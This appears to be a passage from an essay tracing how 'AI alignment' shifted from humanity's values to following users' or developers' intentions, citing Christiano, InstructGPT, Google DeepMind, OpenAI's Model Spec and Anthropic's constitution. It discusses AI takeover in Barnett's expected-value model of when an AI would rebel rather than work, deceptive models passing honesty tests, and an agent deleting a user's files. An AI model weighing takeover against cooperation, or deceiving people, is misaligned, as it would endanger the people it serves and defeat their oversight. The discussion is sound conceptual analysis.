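The Codex rule also depends less on motives than the definition it came from. A tired typist may misspell "accommodate" while trying her best, even though she knows the spelling and knows her employer wants it spelled correctly. Under the rule, she is misaligned. A consistent drop in quality across 158 problems is better evidence of an aim than a single mistake is, but it could just as easily come from habit.

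The distinction between misalignment and incompetence spread beyond safety research. The software paper *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) repeats that a system is misaligned if it could do the task but doesn't, not if it fails through incompetence.

### InstructGPT and its customers

Christiano co-wrote OpenAI's next important paper on the subject, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), but the paper took its definition of alignment from the DeepMind agenda. It said that the meaning of alignment had long been vague and confusing, and cited the Codex paper, Gabriel and the DeepMind agenda as competing proposals. It followed the DeepMind agenda in aiming for models that act in accordance with the user's intentions. Jan Leike, the agenda's lead author, had since moved to OpenAI and was one of the leaders of the team.

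The researchers started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred a smaller version of InstructGPT, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, to GPT-3.

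Ouyang and colleagues counted both explicit and implicit intentions as part of what a user wants. A user who asks for a summary explicitly wants a summary, and implicitly wants it to be true and free of abuse. For practical purposes, Ouyang and colleagues adopted another group's standard that an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness covers the environment and people other than the user, so this standard goes beyond serving an operator.

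Neither part of the standard measures what the model is trying to do. The researchers explained that testing honesty would require comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, which they had no way to read, so they measured whether the statements were true. A model can therefore pass this test while trying to deceive, if what it says happens to be true, or fail by sincerely repeating a common mistake.

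It is also hard to say who the operator was. A customer typed a request, and a contractor guessed what it meant, following guidelines the researchers had written. The contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a website for as long as possible, which those people might not want. They said they had aligned the model to the preferences of particular contractors and researchers, and did not claim that these were the right people to align it to.

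The two main training runs on Ouyang and colleagues' largest model used less than 2 per cent as much computation as training GPT-3 itself (about 65 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640). In 2017 Christiano had said he would be happy with a 10 per cent overhead for scoring an agent and training it to behave well. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was a more cost-effective way to improve the product than training larger models.

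In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to find out within four years how to make AI much smarter than people "follow human intent". The announcement doesn't mention Christiano, but its plan resembles his in using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. It also draws a similar boundary, leaving misuse, economic disruption and discrimination to other teams. But "human intent" is vaguer than Christiano's "what H wants", because humanity has no single intent and the announcement doesn't specify an operator.

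In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, then at OpenAI, and his university co-authors Chan and Mindermann called an AI's goals misaligned if they conflict with human interests. Like Christiano, they were concerned with what an AI aims at, but they compared its aims with people's interests instead of an operator's wishes.

### What "aligned" means now

Of the recent company documents, Google DeepMind's comes closest to the 2018 definition. Its lead author is Rohin Shah, who had defended that definition in 2018. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide severe risks from AI into four areas:

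- **Misuse:** a user tells the AI to do harm that its developer doesn't want.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without realizing it, for instance by overloading a power line that it doesn't know needs repair.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organizations and AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

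They say in a footnote that misalignment, defined this way, covers only part of what other researchers have included under alignment. They separate misalignment from mistakes much as Shah earlier separated motivation from competence. His team also leaves mistakes out of its plans, for much the same reason he gave then.

However, the AI now answers to its developer, so an AI that faithfully helps a hacker is no longer a clear success for alignment. If it knows that its developer would object, it seems to fit the definitions of both misuse and misalignment, which Shah and colleagues allow to overlap. They also interpret "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a model whose training has led it to believe honestly that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. If such a model sincerely thought that its operator would agree on reflection, Christiano could call this a mistake about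 what she wants.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists "misaligned goals" separately from execution errors and harmful instructions, but it includes misunderstandings under misaligned goals. Its example is an assistant that deletes all of a user's files after she asks it to clean up her desktop. Christiano would call an assistant that had honestly misunderstood her aligned but incompetent. The Model Spec also requires models to follow instructions from OpenAI first, then from the businesses that build products with them, then from users.

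Anthropic has gone furthest toward giving an AI values of its own. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be helpful, but also to be a good and wise agent that would refuse to do something seriously wrong even if Anthropic asked. The company considered training Claude to care only about conforming to some outside authority, but worried that if such a model ever stopped conforming, it would have no other ethics to fall back on. Anthropic also didn't trust its training enough to rely on Claude's values alone, so for now it asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude's broader ethical judgment would favor doing so. This combines the older aim of good values with something close to Christiano's corrigibility.

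The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, defines alignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions or values, without specifying which. It adds that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

In studies of AI products, "misalignment" can mean almost any failure to satisfy the user. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyzed 20,574 sessions of programmers working with AI agents, divides misalignment into failures to do what the programmer explicitly asked and failures to infer what the programmer meant. The second group includes cases where the agent tried hard to work out what the programmer meant but guessed wrong.

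| Source | Whose intent or values? | Does an honest mistake count as misalignment? | What "aligned" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025 | The developer's | No, if the AI didn't know it would do harm | Following intent |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | OpenAI's, then businesses', then users' | Yes, if the AI misunderstood the task | Following intent, within OpenAI's limits |
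| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Developers', users', communities' or society's | Not stated | Either |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Those of Anthropic, businesses and users, and Claude's own | Not stated | Both |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026 | The programmer's | Yes | Following intent |

### Serving someone for pay

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, thought it mattered a great deal whether an AI serves H because it shares her values or because she pays it. In his example, a person hires an AI that cares only about paperclips. The AI does the job well and spends its wages on paperclips, and both are better off.

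Barnett thought alignment looked easier if AIs had to trade with people rather than share their values. Engineers may have to match a person's values almost perfectly, whereas trade requires only laws, contracts and enough mutual benefit to keep both sides cooperating. An AI that could earn a good living would have little reason to risk a violent takeover, which might fail and would waste resources even if it succeeded.

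His argument has a simple structure. Let W be what an AI can gain by working within the law, V what it would gain from a successful takeover, L what it would lose in a failed one, and p the chance of success. If the AI cares only about its expected gain, it keeps working as long as

W > p × V − (1 − p) × L.

Suppose that W is 20, V is 100 and L is 50. With a 30 per cent chance of success, a takeover is worth 30 − 35 = −5, which is less than W, so the AI goes to work. With a 60 per cent chance, it is worth 60 − 20 = 40, which is more than W, so the AI rebels. These invented numbers illustrate where the opposing view comes from. Barnett attributed to Yudkowsky the view that trade between people and far more intelligent machines will not work. On that view, such machines would need people no more than people need ants, and their chance of success would be high.

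Barnett replied that there may never be a small group of AI systems able to impose its will on everyone else, and that AI systems might support the rule of law because each will someday be obsolete and need its protection. This is possible, but the AI's good behavior would then depend on how power is distributed around it. An AI that serves its operator for pay therefore fits the wording of the 2018 definition but lacks the property Christiano wanted, one that a weak agent and a very strong one could share.

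### Aligned with selfish people

At the end of 2023, Barnett also argued that aligning AI should not be confused with making moral progress. He expected that giving people AI systems that do what they want would mainly be like making them much wealthier, so he looked at what people do with wealth now. In 2019, the median American household gave about 3 per cent of its spending to charity and other voluntary gifts. Most people keep eating meat even if they dislike the suffering it causes. He expected that if AI systems could suffer, and suffering made them more productive, many owners would accept it. He concluded that the moral value of solving alignment was uncertain and might be negative, though unaligned AI could be worse.

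The obvious remedy is to build benevolent AI instead, but Barnett thought few people would buy such an AI, for the same reason that few employers would hire someone who insisted on working for humanity as a whole.

Dai was less worried about selfishness than about moral and strategic mistakes. He suspected that once people became enormously rich, they would run out of selfish things to buy, and most spending would then go to moral aims, which can absorb any amount of money. Barnett answered that people are already far richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. Another participant thought people would pay for AI that restrained them, for example by tricking them into keeping to an exercise plan, and might collectively choose AI that limited their selfishness for their grandchildren's benefit. People do buy such restraints, but mostly to protect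 their own future selves, and a suffering machine couldn't influence what they buy.

Barnett thought AI companies had come to use "aligned" to describe an AI that does what users want while respecting ordinary moral norms. Dai still preferred the broader definition, but wrote that he seemed to have lost that argument.

### Alignment and catastrophe

David Krueger, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2018 agenda, had warned earlier in 2023 against treating "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" as the same thing. Existential safety means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. He wanted to keep "alignment" for intent alignment and use a separate term for preventing such disasters.

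Even if an AI is misaligned, people might avoid a catastrophe by restricting what it can access and monitoring everything it does, which Shah and colleagues plan as a second line of defense. And an AI that faithfully serves its user can help that user cause a catastrophe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that both misaligned and aligned AI carry catastrophic risks, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse more dangerous. In a small example, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size when researchers told it to be as biased as possible, because it was better at following instructions.

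Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this trade-off is inevitable. They say developers can, in principle, align an AI in ways that don't make it more useful to a terrorist, and they consider good governance especially important. Their argument is a strong reason not to call a product safe merely because it is aligned with its user. But it doesn't make intent alignment less urgent, since an AI that works against everyone would also be little help in governing misuse.

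Dai agreed with Krueger that people were mixing the terms up, but he wanted to restore the broad meaning of "alignment". He blamed the confusion mainly on Christiano's post, though he thought Christiano probably hadn't intended it. Christiano again objected that the broad definition leaves almost nothing out, and added research on AI ethics and on the fair distribution of AI's benefits to his examples. He said that anyone who adopted that definition could hardly complain when the word came to mean anything at all.

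### Why developers may prefer instructions

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argued in 2024 that the builders of the first AI with general human-level abilities would probably aim for a system that follows instructions rather than one that acts on human values. He thought this would be easier, because nobody would have to describe human values precisely and the people in charge could correct the AI as it grew more capable. Those people would also usually rather keep control than let an AI act on its own idea of what is good. To avoid disasters caused by taking instructions too literally, the AI would work out what people meant and check with them before doing anything important.

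Gabriel had already argued that such plans run into difficulty when a system works much faster than people. It can't wait for directions at every step, so it needs to make sound decisions by default in situations nobody foresaw. Checking only the important decisions reduces the delay, but the AI then has to judge which ones are important, and that depends partly on what people value. Herd himself worried that if many people each command a powerful and obedient AI, some may use theirs to attack the others.

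Anthropic's constitution is a partial counterexample to Herd's prediction, since it aims for an AI with values of its own. But it gives priority to human oversight for now, as his reasoning would predict for a company that isn't sure its training has worked.

### The post or the product?

Christiano's 2018 post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* influenced safety researchers. Forum posts continued to link to it until at least January 2025, the Codex researchers based a test on its definition, and Shah used its main distinction in Google DeepMind's plans. Christiano's years at OpenAI probably also gave him some influence there that doesn't appear in citations.

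The case for commercial pressure is that it is enough to explain why "aligned" came to mean following users' intentions within limits. A company that sells a chatbot has to make it do what customers ask and stop it from doing things that would embarrass the company or hurt people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a still cruder standard, under which developers give users whatever their clicks suggest they want. The language for this was also available without Christiano's post. Taylor and her colleagues had written about the operators' interests in 2016, and OpenAI took the phrase "user's intention" from Leike and colleagues.

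The two explanations account for different parts of the change. Demand for useful products probably explains most of the move from humanity's values to users' wishes, which would probably have happened even if Christiano had never written the post. His influence is easiest to see where researchers distinguish a bad motive from an honest mistake, as the Codex paper and Google DeepMind's plan do. Companies have less commercial reason to draw that distinction, because a customer whose files are deleted by an agent wants them back whether or not the agent meant to delete them.
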